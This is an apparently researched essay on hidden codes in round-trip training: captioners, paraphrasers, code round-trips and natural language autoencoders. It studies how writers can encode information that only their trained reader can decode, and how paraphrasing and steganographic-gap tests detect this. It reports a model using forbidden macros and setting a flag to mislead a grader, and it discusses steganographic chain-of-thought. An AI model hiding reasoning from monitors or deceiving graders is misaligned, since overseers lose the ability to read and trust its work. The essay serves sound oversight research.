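The writer combines a frozen image-recognition network with a small trainable one that fills 75 positions with tokens from a set of about 46,000. None of the tokens are punctuation. A message can therefore hold at most about 1,160 bits. During training, each position holds a blend of word vectors that gradually sharpens towards a single word. Wang and Lee's summarizer had hidden information in such blends. Wei and colleagues report that the sharpening was enough to close the gap between the blends used in training and the real words used after it.

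De-Diffusion calls the result a "scrambled caption". Human annotators described one photograph as "A white dog is sleeping on a street and a bicycle." De-Diffusion's caption includes "white creamy labrador retriever lying lying resting threshold lying an onto slate footpath", and later mentions a blue bicycle, an umbrella and a blurred street. It is hard to read, but a person can work out most of the picture.

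| | LQAE | De-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 256 tokens | 75 tokens |
| Network that draws the image | Trained with the writer | Frozen text-to-image model |
| Sample text | Names and fragments | Repetitive description |
| Outside language model | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2-L |
| Accuracy, five classes, one example each | 15.7% (45.9% with examples repeated) | 97.0% |

Picking one of the five labels at random would score 20 percent. Part of De-Diffusion's lead comes from better components. PaLM 2-L is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, but De-Diffusion still scored 87.9 percent with Llama 2 as the language model. The image-recognition network matters more, because earlier training on captioned images had already given it some connection between pictures and words.

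In one experiment, Wei and colleagues removed that advantage by training the image network from scratch on images alone, so the frozen reader was its only source of information about which words match which images. Accuracy was 72.2 percent, far below 97 percent but well above LQAE's best. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that a writer can learn the ordinary meanings of words from a frozen reader.

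Language models could also use De-Diffusion's text to answer questions about individual images. On a standard set of visual questions, PaLM 2-L answered 65.2 percent correctly from De-Diffusion's text and 63.1 percent from human captions. With no description, it got 43.4 percent by guessing from the question. On questions that needed outside knowledge, it did slightly better with human captions (59.0 percent) than with De-Diffusion's text (57.0 percent). Neither paper reports a test with human readers.

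Some of the text is probably confabulated. The message for a photograph of a train includes "pretoria namibia", although Pretoria is in South Africa, and the message for a picture of a man with a teddy bear includes both Tallinn and Salzburg. These names may help the generator produce the right sort of architecture or light, but an outside reader may take them literally. ChatGPT, for example, placed the sleeping dog on a street in Milan because the text included "milan".

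### Giving the text to another generator

Giving the captions to a second image generator, one not trained with the captioner, is a useful test for private conventions and needs no human raters. A plain description should still work with the new generator, but a private convention should fail. If the captioner and its original generator had agreed that "punk" means "child", as Lee and colleagues' translators did, the second generator would draw a punk.

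Wei and colleagues gave De-Diffusion's text to Stable Diffusion 2, which had played no part in training, and compared the regenerated images with the originals using FID, a measure of how far apart two collections of images are (lower is better). De-Diffusion's text scored 6.43 (an appendix gives 6.63), while the best human captions scored 8.08. Sample images from Midjourney, Imagen and Stable Diffusion XL also resembled the originals.

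The scored test is not fully independent, because Stable Diffusion 2 converts text into numbers with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the same text encoder that De-Diffusion's reader uses. If that encoder responds usefully to a fragment like "resembrelating", which appears in the text for a photograph of a skier, both generators benefit. Imagen's published version uses a different text encoder, which makes it a more independent test in that respect, but the evidence from it consists of selected pictures.

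Generators with different encoders may have learned from many of the same captioned web images. They can then share associations that most people don't have, such as how pictures tagged "vscocam" look, a word that appears in De-Diffusion's output. The language models that answered questions have less in common with these generators because they had no image generator's text encoder, though they also learned from web text.

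FID is also limited here because it compares whole collections of images, so pairing the regenerated images with the wrong originals would not change the score. The question-answering results are better evidence that each message describes its own image.

As with SumOne's summaries, successful transfer doesn't rule out a small code added to a good description. A developer could test for one by having the original reader and an unrelated reader each rebuild the same images, first from human captions and then from De-Diffusion's text. If switching to De-Diffusion's text improved the original reader's images much more than the unrelated reader's, the difference would estimate the steganographic gap. Wei and colleagues don't report this comparison.

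### Odd strings that work on a frozen reader

A frozen reader can't learn a new convention, but it may already respond to strings that mean nothing to people. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) gives examples from OpenAI's image generator. The model often drew gibberish when asked to put words in a picture, and some of that gibberish worked as a prompt. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to produce birds, and another string sometimes produced insects.

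Nobody had trained a writer to find these strings. De-Diffusion's writer gets a much stronger training signal, because gradients from the frozen reader show which words would lower the loss.

De-Diffusion's text shows some signs of adapting to the image generator that reads it. The phrase "consist though towards" appears in the messages for a jar of fruit and for the skier. A phrase that appears regardless of the picture carries little information about it, so it isn't much of a covert encoding. It may just help the generator use the other words.

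Two of Wei and colleagues' experiments are also consistent with this explanation. Increasing the trainable part of the writer from five layers to nine worsened FID on Stable Diffusion from 6.43 to 6.76 and lowered classification accuracy from 97.0 to 93.1 percent. Wei and colleagues suggest that a larger writer can overfit to its reader. Allowing punctuation worsened FID to 6.85, which they attribute to having less room for content words. Punctuation that only the original reader could interpret would also worsen FID. Scores from the original reader would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper includes only results from other readers.

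### Reinforcement learning on regenerated images

Newer systems start from multimodal language models that already write fluent captions. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) first used the round trip to rank captions from 11 existing models. A frozen generator, Stable Diffusion 3, produced an image from each caption, and DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, compared it with the original. The ranking agreed with human preferences 58.6 and 61.2 percent of the time on two sets of detailed captions. This is only modestly better than chance, though GPT-4o did about as well (61.3 and 60.0 percent). Such weak agreement leaves a lot of room for captions to score well for the wrong reasons.

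Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, used the same reader and similarity measure as a direct reward. The writer produces eight captions of a photograph, and each caption's reward R becomes

A = (R − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes captions with a positive A more likely. Because of the division, a small difference between eight nearly equal captions counts as much as a large one, so training could still reinforce an odd choice of words that helps only slightly. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 counteracts this.

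The captions stayed about the same length and became more accurate. The table gives results before and after training for three of the four models tested. The caption score is out of 100 and covers objects, their attributes and their relations. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 6, and higher is better.

| Writer | Length in tokens | Caption score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 209 → 203 | 59.4 → 62.1 | 3.63 → 3.71 |
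| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 176 → 199 | 59.2 → 62.4 | 3.78 → 4.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 385 → 385 | 61.7 → 63.1 | 3.85 → 4.02 |

The scoring relies on human annotations and outside language models, so these gains can't come from a code that only Stable Diffusion can interpret. The published samples are ordinary prose and keep filler that can hardly help a generator, such as a remark that a snorkeler "adds a human element to the scene". This suggests fairly light optimisation, as the models trained on each of 83,000 photographs only once. The results are therefore weak evidence of what much longer training would do.

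When Krestenitis and colleagues replaced the similarity measure DreamSim with LPIPS, which focuses more on low-level structure, the 2-billion-parameter model's score on a test in which questions are answered from its captions fell from 69.7 to 64.1, below its starting score. Its hallucination score also got worse. Rewarding detail that captions don't normally express seems to have made them less useful, although the paper doesn't examine whether their wording covertly encoded any of that detail.

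In *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller KL weight of 0.000001. In their main system, the image generator is frozen and receives the caption writer's last hidden state instead of the caption's words. This hidden state consists of continuous numbers computed after the writer has seen the image. It can carry visual information that the caption leaves out, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the words contain everything the generator used.

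Captions grew steadily longer during training, without any instruction to add detail. Four commercial language models, acting as judges, chose the trained model's captions over the untrained model's 76 percent of the time on average, with individual judges ranging from 63 to 99 percent. Yan and colleagues print fluent examples but don't measure readability separately.

Among other visual tasks, accuracy at recognizing small objects rose from 5 to 45 percent, but random guessing would have scored 27, so the original model may have failed partly by not following the answer format. Accuracy fell from 75.0 to 68.8 percent at reading text in images and from 70.0 to 58.4 percent at understanding documents. The reward uses a model called CLIP to compare images by their general content, and probably gives little credit for getting every letter right.

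*CapRL++* (2026) rewards a caption according to how accurately a language model can answer multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone, rather than by regenerating the image. Only details that the questions ask about earn a reward, but the captioning model still learned to write longer, repetitive captions to cover more possible questions, until the developers added a length term. *Re³Cap* (2026), which reviews both kinds of reward, concludes that reinforcement learning for captions still lags behind supervised training.

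## Paraphrases as the message and as noise

Captions and summaries leave out facts, but a good paraphrase keeps every fact and changes only the words. In paraphrase reconstruction, the reader therefore has to restore the original wording. A paraphraser can instead be placed between the writer and the reader, where it acts as noise and can destroy information hidden in the wording.

### One sentence and its paraphrase

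The sentence "The council postponed the vote because two members were ill" can be paraphrased as "As two councillors were sick, the council delayed its vote." From the paraphrase, a reader can recover everything the original reported, but not whether it used "postponed" or "delayed", "because" or "as", "members" or "councillors", "ill" or "sick", or whether it put the reason first or last. If both options are equally likely for each of these five choices, there are 32 possible originals, and the reader assigns the correct one a log-probability of −3.47 nats.

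A clearer or more accurate paraphrase can't raise that score, because the meaning is already complete. The score can rise only through I(X;Z|M), the information in the choice of words. The writer of the quarterly-report summary could have stated the missing figures openly if it had more room, but here the writer can gain the last 3.47 nats by copying the original words, which defeats the purpose of paraphrasing, or by making its own word choices depend on the original's. A penalty for shared words prevents only the copying, because a paraphrase with no shared words can still determine the original exactly if the writer's substitutions are regular and the reader has learned them.

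### Separate channels for meaning and form

One remedy is a bottleneck too narrow to carry the exact wording. In *Unsupervised Paraphrasing without Translation*, Roy and Grangier (2019) trained an autoencoder on single English sentences. Its message is a numerical code, from which the decoder generates the paraphrase. The encoder turns a sentence into vectors and replaces each part with the nearest of 65,536 learned vectors, so each replacement carries at most 16 bits. Roy and Grangier hoped that related sentences would share a code.

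On its own, this bottleneck lost too much meaning. The model scored a true paraphrase above randomly chosen sentences in 69 percent of comparisons. Roy and Grangier then added a second path that mixes some of the encoder's original vector back in, with a penalty on how much, and the success rate rose to 94 percent. But because the second path carries continuous numbers, it can also carry information about the original wording.

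A network doesn't learn to distinguish meaning from form just because its capacity is limited. One of their test sentences described leaders as critical of donor countries that had not kept a promise to provide funds on time. The model's paraphrase made them "critical of helping countries meet their pledge not to provide funds". Most of the new words are close synonyms of the old ones, but the paraphrase reverses the meaning of the pledge.

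In *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing*, Hosking and Lapata (2021) introduced SEPARATOR, a system that encodes a question's form separately from its meaning. It learns from groups of questions with the same meaning. To rebuild "How heavy is a moose?", it takes the meaning from a differently worded question about the weight of a moose and the form from "How much is a surgeon's income?", which has the same structure but an unrelated meaning. The form code consists of four symbols with 256 possible values each, so it can carry at most 32 bits.

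The part of the network that encodes meaning never receives the target's wording, so it cannot hide that wording in its code. The network receives the form openly and separately, as Augmented CycleGAN did with the missing detail. To test whether the codes separated meaning from form, Hosking and Lapata took a question and found the test question with the closest code. When they compared meaning codes, the closest question had the same meaning 94 percent of the time and the same structure 5 percent of the time. When they compared form codes, it had the same meaning 7 percent of the time and the same structure 87 percent of the time. In a version without the structural example, both codes found questions with the same meaning, and neither was much use for finding questions with the same structure.

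Models still had an incentive to copy their input. On one of Hosking and Lapata's two datasets, returning the question unchanged scored 37.1 BLEU against human paraphrases, slightly more than SEPARATOR's 36.4. People's paraphrases share many words, so the input is a good guess at the target. A plain autoencoder trained on the same pairs scored 40.1, but the overlap between its outputs and its inputs was 75.7 BLEU, compared with 35.4 for SEPARATOR. Hosking and Lapata call this copying "parroting". Their remedy needs groups of known paraphrases, so it doesn't work on unlabelled text.

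### Scoring code by what it does

A developer can also keep a readable message and stop asking for the exact source. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, did this for computer code. A model describes a passage of code in at most 128 characters. A program then replaces the passage with that description, and the same model writes new code to fit. The score is

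RTC(x) = E[ sim(x, x̂) ]

where x is the original passage and x̂ is the new one. The function sim equals 1 if the program with the new passage passes all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what code does, and 0 if it doesn't. The average runs over several descriptions and reconstructions.

Two passages of code that behave alike get the same score whatever their variables are called, so hiding the variable names would not raise it. Behaviour that the description omits still matters. In one example, a description explained an operation correctly but left out the condition under which it should run. If the score were a training reward, the model would have an incentive to hide that condition in the description. Allamanis and colleagues had no unit tests for edits to existing code, so they required an exact match, which makes wording matter again to some extent.

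They used the score to evaluate models, so it created no incentive during training. It works well for that purpose. Across seven models, it had a 0.96 correlation with the usual score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

Surrounding code often makes a missing passage easy to guess, so Allamanis and colleagues also measured how much the description helped. They replaced it with a generic comment and subtracted the resulting score from the original one. On 58 open-source projects, the descriptions added 21.5 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 7.0 for the smaller Gemini Nano 2. Calculating a steganographic gap requires both this "forward lift" and the lift that the same descriptions give an unrelated model. They deliberately used one model in both directions because a second model might misunderstand the first one's descriptions. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it would also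 hide any private convention in the descriptions.

Allamanis and colleagues warn that the first model could also copy the code into its description, and the second could copy it back for a perfect score. They consider this unlikely in ordinary models but say it could "arise naturally" in a model trained on the score. Their length limit wouldn't always prevent it, because the passages were 32 to 384 characters long and the shorter ones would fit whole into a description.

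*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) uses the same kind of round trip to select training data for a hardware design language, and supports the method with a theorem. Under the paper's definition of equivalence, if the round trip always preserves what the code does, then the description and the new code must each be correct. The theorem can't cover models that share a private convention, because they can rebuild the code from a description that is false in ordinary English.

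### What noise does to thirty word choices

Some tasks do need the exact source. The developer can then try to destroy the hidden information on its way to the reader, as researchers did with Gaussian noise in CycleGAN's maps. If a paraphraser turns the message Z into Z′, and the reader sees only Z′, the data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z)

The data processing inequality implies that a paraphraser working from the message alone cannot add information about the source. One that also saw the source could put information back. The inequality covers open and hidden information together, so it doesn't determine which kind the paraphraser loses. A useful paraphraser loses much more of the hidden information than of the open information.

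The quarterly-report summary, with its 30 two-way word choices, shows how quickly the hidden part can shrink. Suppose that the paraphraser switches each word to its alternative with probability p, independently of the others. The most information that can reliably get through is

C = 30 × (1 − H(p)) bits, with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table also shows the most extra reward the code could earn with this capacity, minus the KL penalty for using the code, at a weight of 0.1.

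| Chance of a switch (p) | Capacity in bits | Most extra reward in nats | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.1 |

At p = 0.1 the code can carry one of the three missing figures and part of another, and at 0.25 it can't carry even one. These are upper limits, which a code confined to 30 words would not reach. Noise and the penalty also reinforce each other. A penalty weight of 0.1 was far too small to deter use of the code by itself, but it is enough once the paraphraser switches about a third of the words.

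Switching a tenth of the words reduces the capacity much more than deleting a tenth, which left up to 27 bits in the machine translation example. A reader can notice a gap, but it can't tell which words the paraphraser switched. The capacity also depends on how unpredictable the changes are, not how many there are. If the paraphraser switched every word every time, the reader could learn to switch them back, and the capacity would return to 30 bits. A heavily rewritten text can therefore still contain hidden information. Real paraphrasers leave many words alone and change others in regular ways rather than at random, so their effect has to be measured.

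### Hidden bits that survived in 2023

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, made an early measurement of how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They hid a random string of bits in a language model's answer, had another model paraphrase the answer, and checked how often a decoder recovered the whole string. If the decoder recovers a long string of n bits a fraction f of the time, the paraphrased answer carries about fn bits on average. They tested this on 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions.

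Some of their methods hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering the answer's quality. After paraphrasing, nearly all of them conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, and the only ones that conveyed more than 1 bit were those that damaged the answers most. Roger and Greenblatt summarise the result as at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 100-word summary could hide just under 2 bits. In the synonym example, a paraphraser would have to switch each word with a probability of about 0.36 to limit the hidden message as much.

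Most of their experiments used GPT-4 to write the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase them. They wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden information, because one that could read it might also preserve it.

A weaker model may also spoil text it doesn't fully understand when paraphrasing it. On the mathematics questions, the paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the general instructions, paraphrasing lowered answer quality by 8 percent, as measured by how often a judge preferred the answers to a reference. Roger and Greenblatt expect program code to be harder to paraphrase safely.

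Their result applies to 2023 models and to hiding methods that the researchers designed. Those methods could use programs and secrets shared in advance, which may have made them stronger than anything a model would learn by itself. But Roger and Greenblatt warn that a model trained for a long time with reinforcement learning might exploit irregularities in language that people haven't noticed.

### Measuring what each reader can use

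Roger and Greenblatt knew which bits they had hidden. With a trained writer, nobody knows in advance what to look for, and the steganographic gap addresses this. Anwar and colleagues define it formally for families of possible readers. The information that a family V can use in a chosen task is

I(V) = U(V, Z) − U(V)

where U(V, Z) and U(V) are the best average scores that any reader in the family can reach with and without the message. Dividing the gap by the usable information of the receiver, the reader that knows the code, gives the share of its benefit that the sentinel misses. In one test, a model trained to use substitute words gained 52 percentage points of accuracy from its own reasoning text. A sentinel without that training gained only about 4 points, so the normalised gap was 0.92. When the same model played both parts, the gap was close to zero.

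The result depends on the choice of sentinel. A weak sentinel may miss information because it is a poor reader, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several. Because a weak sentinel starts from a lower score, it can also gain more from a plain text than the receiver does, which makes the gap negative. Sentinels with more time to reason worked out some of the substitutions, which narrowed the gap.

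The gap also depends on the task. In one set of partly encoded texts, there was almost no gap when readers had to find the answer to a problem, but a large one when they had to detect remarks about being tested. A round trip has an advantage here because it comes with a natural task, rebuilding the source.

Anwar and colleagues used a similar comparison to examine paraphrasers. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that signalled the applicant's nationality in one of six ways, and to predict the lender's decision from the summary. Nationality always predicted the decision, while the financial details did so only about 70 percent of the time. The model always predicted the decision correctly from the summaries before they were paraphrased.

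For the four signals carried by wording or layout, a mild paraphrasing prompt left the reader's accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, and a more aggressive prompt left it between 38 and 74 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The reader was trained on unparaphrased summaries, so one trained on the paraphrases might recover more. Information carried by the choice of points in a text can also survive paraphrasing.

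A model that compared summaries before and after paraphrasing found that the aggressive version also changed the meaning in 16 percent of cases, against 3 percent for the mild version. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, and in another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half". The changes also biased a separate reader towards predicting acceptance. On summaries with no hidden signal, it became better at recognising applications that the lender had accepted (from 71 to 74 percent) and worse at recognising rejected ones (from 67 to 59 percent), because vaguer wording removed many of the warning signs.

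This makes a before-and-after test hard to interpret. If reconstruction gets worse after paraphrasing, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the content. If it stays the same, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived. Giving the same paraphrase to a sentinel helps, since damaged content should make both readers perform worse. But Anwar and colleagues taught their model the signals directly, and a code that grew out of reinforcement learning might be fainter and easier to remove.

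### Paraphrasing during training

A developer can use a paraphraser to test a finished writer, as researchers have done with explanations from natural language autoencoders, or can include it in every round of training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) draws this distinction for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Roger and Greenblatt studied the first situation. They applied the paraphraser after the writer's weights were frozen, so their figures don't cover a writer that has had a chance to adapt.

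Using a paraphraser during training changes the reward. Information that the paraphraser destroys no longer helps the reader, so the writer gets no reward for including it, while a plain statement that keeps its meaning is rewarded as much as before. This is an advantage over testing afterwards because it reduces the incentive to develop a code. But the writer is also rewarded for any hidden information that gets through, and the reader can learn to decode paraphrased messages. Over many rounds, training favours whatever this particular paraphraser leaves intact.

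Experiments with a cruder filter show that writers do adapt. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning contained certain strings that it would normally use to solve a problem. The model changed its wording and kept the information. In one task, it answered correctly 98 percent of the time, but only about 55 percent when the researchers overwrote the first of the new terms with a fixed one, so the model was using the new terms to reach its answers. In another task, the model also replaced strings of the same kind that had never been penalised. A fixed list of strings is much easier to get around than a paraphraser, so these results don't show how far a model would adapt to rewriting.

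Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying a different one. A code adapted to the first may fail with the second. Testing with a different paraphraser is also useful, because a writer that does well with the one it trained on may have learned either how to write plainly or what that paraphraser preserves.

Anwar and colleagues trained the paraphraser instead of the writer. They rewarded it for narrowing the steganographic gap and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed. It nearly closed the gap, mostly by making the hidden information available to the sentinel rather than by removing it for the receiver. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the information in a text but not how much of it a given reader can use. Such a paraphraser helps the person monitoring the messages, but in a round trip it would leave the reward for hidden information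 in place, because the original reader could still use everything the writer had hidden.

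## Natural language autoencoders

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the source is a list of numbers from inside a language model. Nobody can read these numbers, so a person can't check the explanation against them as they could check a caption against its photograph or a summary against its document. If the explanation leaves something out, or encodes it in a way that only the trained reader can interpret, a person can't detect this by comparing the explanation with the source.

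### What an activation is

A language model splits text into tokens. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Every layer changes the list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. The list at a given layer is called an activation. An activation from partway up the stack can hold information about the text's topic, language and document type, and about what is likely to come next.

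An activation can also hold a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs at Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before Claude had written anything, they used their NLA to turn the activation at the end of that line into text, which repeatedly mentions a rabbit. Claude then ended the second line with "rabbit".

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for such unspoken content when it audits a model before release. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although its instructions forbade macros, then set a flag in its code to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA explanations described the flag as a way to mislead a grader. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's account for general readers, also describes an exercise in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned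 model. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3 percent without one.

An auditor also draws conclusions from what the explanations leave out. Šekrst and Geld (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a regulator could take a missing explanation as "exoneration". If the writer had learned to encode thoughts about a grader in its choice of adjectives, the reconstruction would be good, but the auditor would find no mention of the grader.

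### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. The writer, which they call the activation verbalizer, is a complete copy. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector in four or five short passages. The system replaces the numbers that normally represent that token with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The writer then generates text as usual.

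The reader, or activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. For the main Claude NLAs, that layer was about two-thirds of the way up. The reader processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The pair minimises

L = E[ ‖h − r(z)‖² ]

where h is the activation, scaled to length one, z is the explanation and r(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

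FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. In each training round, the writer samples a group of explanations for every activation in a batch. Both models then take one training step on these explanations, the reader by regression and the writer by reinforcement learning.

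### The warm start and the penalty

A fresh copy of the model has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, so its first explanations are nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on examples. They cut documents off at random points, record the activation of the last token before the cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They ask Opus for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, in at most 150 to 200 words. One copy, the writer, learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the other, the reader, learns to produce the activation from the summary.

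Opus receives only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. But they give both models a common starting point in ordinary English. When reinforcement learning begins, the reader already associates "rabbit" with activations from text about rabbits, so the writer gets more reward for using the word normally than for an arbitrary substitute.

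FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of steps adds roughly the same amount.

During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the writer from drifting. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty compares the writer's next-token probabilities with those from just after the warm start. This reference stays fixed, unlike the moving one in Attia and Fikri's translation system.

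The explanation must also stay under 500 tokens. This is shorter than the training contexts, so the writer can't copy them whole, but a few hundred words of English still include plenty of word choices that could encode hidden information.

The incentive to hide information remains because, at an FVE of 0.7, the explanation still does not capture 30 percent of the variance. The KL penalty is the only term in the reward that penalizes using a code.

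### How much a code could earn

Suppose that an explanation has 30 free two-way word choices, as the summary of the quarterly report does, and that FVE is 0.7. Suppose also that the remaining error follows a bell curve in each of d independent directions, with the same variance in each. By information theory, b hidden bits can then reduce the remaining squared error to no less than 2^(−2b/d) times its original value.

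With d = 4,000, about the length of an activation vector in a mid-sized open model, 30 bits remove 1 percent of the remaining error and raise FVE by 0.003. If the missing variance lies in only 100 directions, the same 30 bits could raise FVE by 0.10.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the writer with a logarithm of the error. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, the code raises the reward by 20.8/d, where d is the number of directions, and the KL penalty lowers it by 20.8β. The code therefore increases the total reward only when β is below 1/d, which is 0.00025 for 4,000 directions and 0.01 for 100. Many reinforcement-learning methods also divide each reward by the spread within its group. If that spread is 0.05, these thresholds become 20 times larger, or 0.005 and 0.2.

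These figures are idealised, but they suggest that a code describing faint detail across thousands of directions would increase the reward very little. A code increases the reward most when a few directions account for much of the missing variance. A plain description will often cover those directions first, because they are likely to reflect something broad, such as the topic or the type of document.

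The logarithm also affects how well the explanations are written. It rewards a reduction in error from 0.2 to 0.1 as much as one from 0.8 to 0.4, so small improvements late in training still matter. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the logarithm in informal experiments, training slowed and some scores fell slightly, but the explanations were substantially better written at the same FVE.

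### Garbled text with a rising score

In the French-to-German translation experiment, the reader model also couldn't recover much of the information missing from the drifted English. In the early NLA runs without a warm start, FVE rose as the text became garbled, so the explanations became more useful to the reader model while becoming less useful to people.

The image system LQAE produced similar gibberish from a decoder trained alongside its encoder. In both cases the failure was obvious. A code inside fluent English is harder to detect, and a warm start that keeps the English fluent removes gibberish as the most obvious warning sign.

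### Rewriting the explanations

To look for hidden information in the final NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations and measured how far FVE fell when the reader used the rewritten versions. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered FVE only slightly. Translation replaces nearly every word, so it should destroy most codes based on English synonyms. The drop in FVE also stayed about the same throughout training, though it should have grown if a code had been developing.

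Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially, possibly more so late in training. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Both delete content, so the drop in FVE isn't clear evidence of a hidden code.

An explanation that contradicts itself can still carry information openly. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offers three wrong surnames, Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. Each contains part of the right surname, so all three together may help the reader more than the single one that a coherent rewrite would have to pick.

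*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar tests on an NLA that Anthropic released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The score in the table is 0 when a reconstruction is no closer to the original activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 when it is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
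| Mask function words | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the explanation's overall meaning. A code in function words such as "the" and "of" could account for at most 15 percent of the score, and some of that 15 percent must come from damaged grammar instead. Denamganaï found an even smaller effect in one released NLA. When a model that took no part in the training rewrote the explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1 percent of the way towards what an explanation of a different conversation would give. However, the rewriting model belongs to the same Qwen family as the model that wrote the explanation, so it may have preserved habits that the two share.

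The couplet tests more directly whether the reader uses words in their ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reader and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The reader had therefore turned an English word into a change in activation that had the same meaning for another copy of the model.

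When FVE barely changes after a rewrite, the rewrite must have kept most of the information the reader uses. This is good evidence that the original text did not hide much information in its wording, order or punctuation.

The rewriting tests provide little evidence about small amounts of hidden information. By the calculation above, destroying 30 hidden bits might lower FVE by only 0.003, which would be too small to distinguish from the drop that paraphrasing normally causes. A single hidden bit, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested, would be even harder to detect. Training would give little reward for hiding that bit, but the rewriting tests couldn't rule it out.

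### Codes that survive a paraphrase

A code can also use the content of an explanation instead of its wording, as when the imaginary factory's location depended on the company's margins. A faithful paraphrase or French translation would preserve such a code.

Dingeto produced codes of this kind in an artificial setting. Small models learned to continue stories built from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took each activation after the story had mentioned the name, place and object but before it mentioned the activity and ending, so the correct content was known exactly. Dingeto first trained a writer and a reader on correct descriptions of whole stories, then continued training by keeping the explanations that gave the best reconstructions.

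In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror and went on to paint. These details were false, but the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Replacing "market", "mirror" or "paint" with another word from the same slot lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, so the reader was using the false words. "Market" may have become the pair's word for "forest", much as "punk" came to mean "child" in the translation experiment. "Paint" can't have stood for an activity in the story, because the activation came from a point before the story mentioned one.

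Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm they were private, Dingeto gave the same explanations to an independent reader that had never trained on the pair's output. In the slots that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. Claims that were both true and useful to the original reader remained useful to the independent one, so it wasn't simply a worse reader.

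The warm start didn't prevent these codes and may have created an opportunity for them. It trained the writer to fill in all five slots, including two that the activation contained no information about. The writer had to guess those words, so they could be used to encode other information. Opus's summaries may have a similar effect in a full-scale NLA if they train the writer to supply specific details that an activation doesn't contain.

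Codes were probably easier to learn in the artificial setting than in real NLAs, because each slot had only 8 to 20 possible words and the template left few other ways to convey information. Dingeto attributes the released NLA's good score to the general meaning of its explanations, not to a private code. Still, the experiment shows that the rewriting tests can miss a code, since "market" would have passed all of them. Replacing the reader is a better test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report it for the Claude NLAs.

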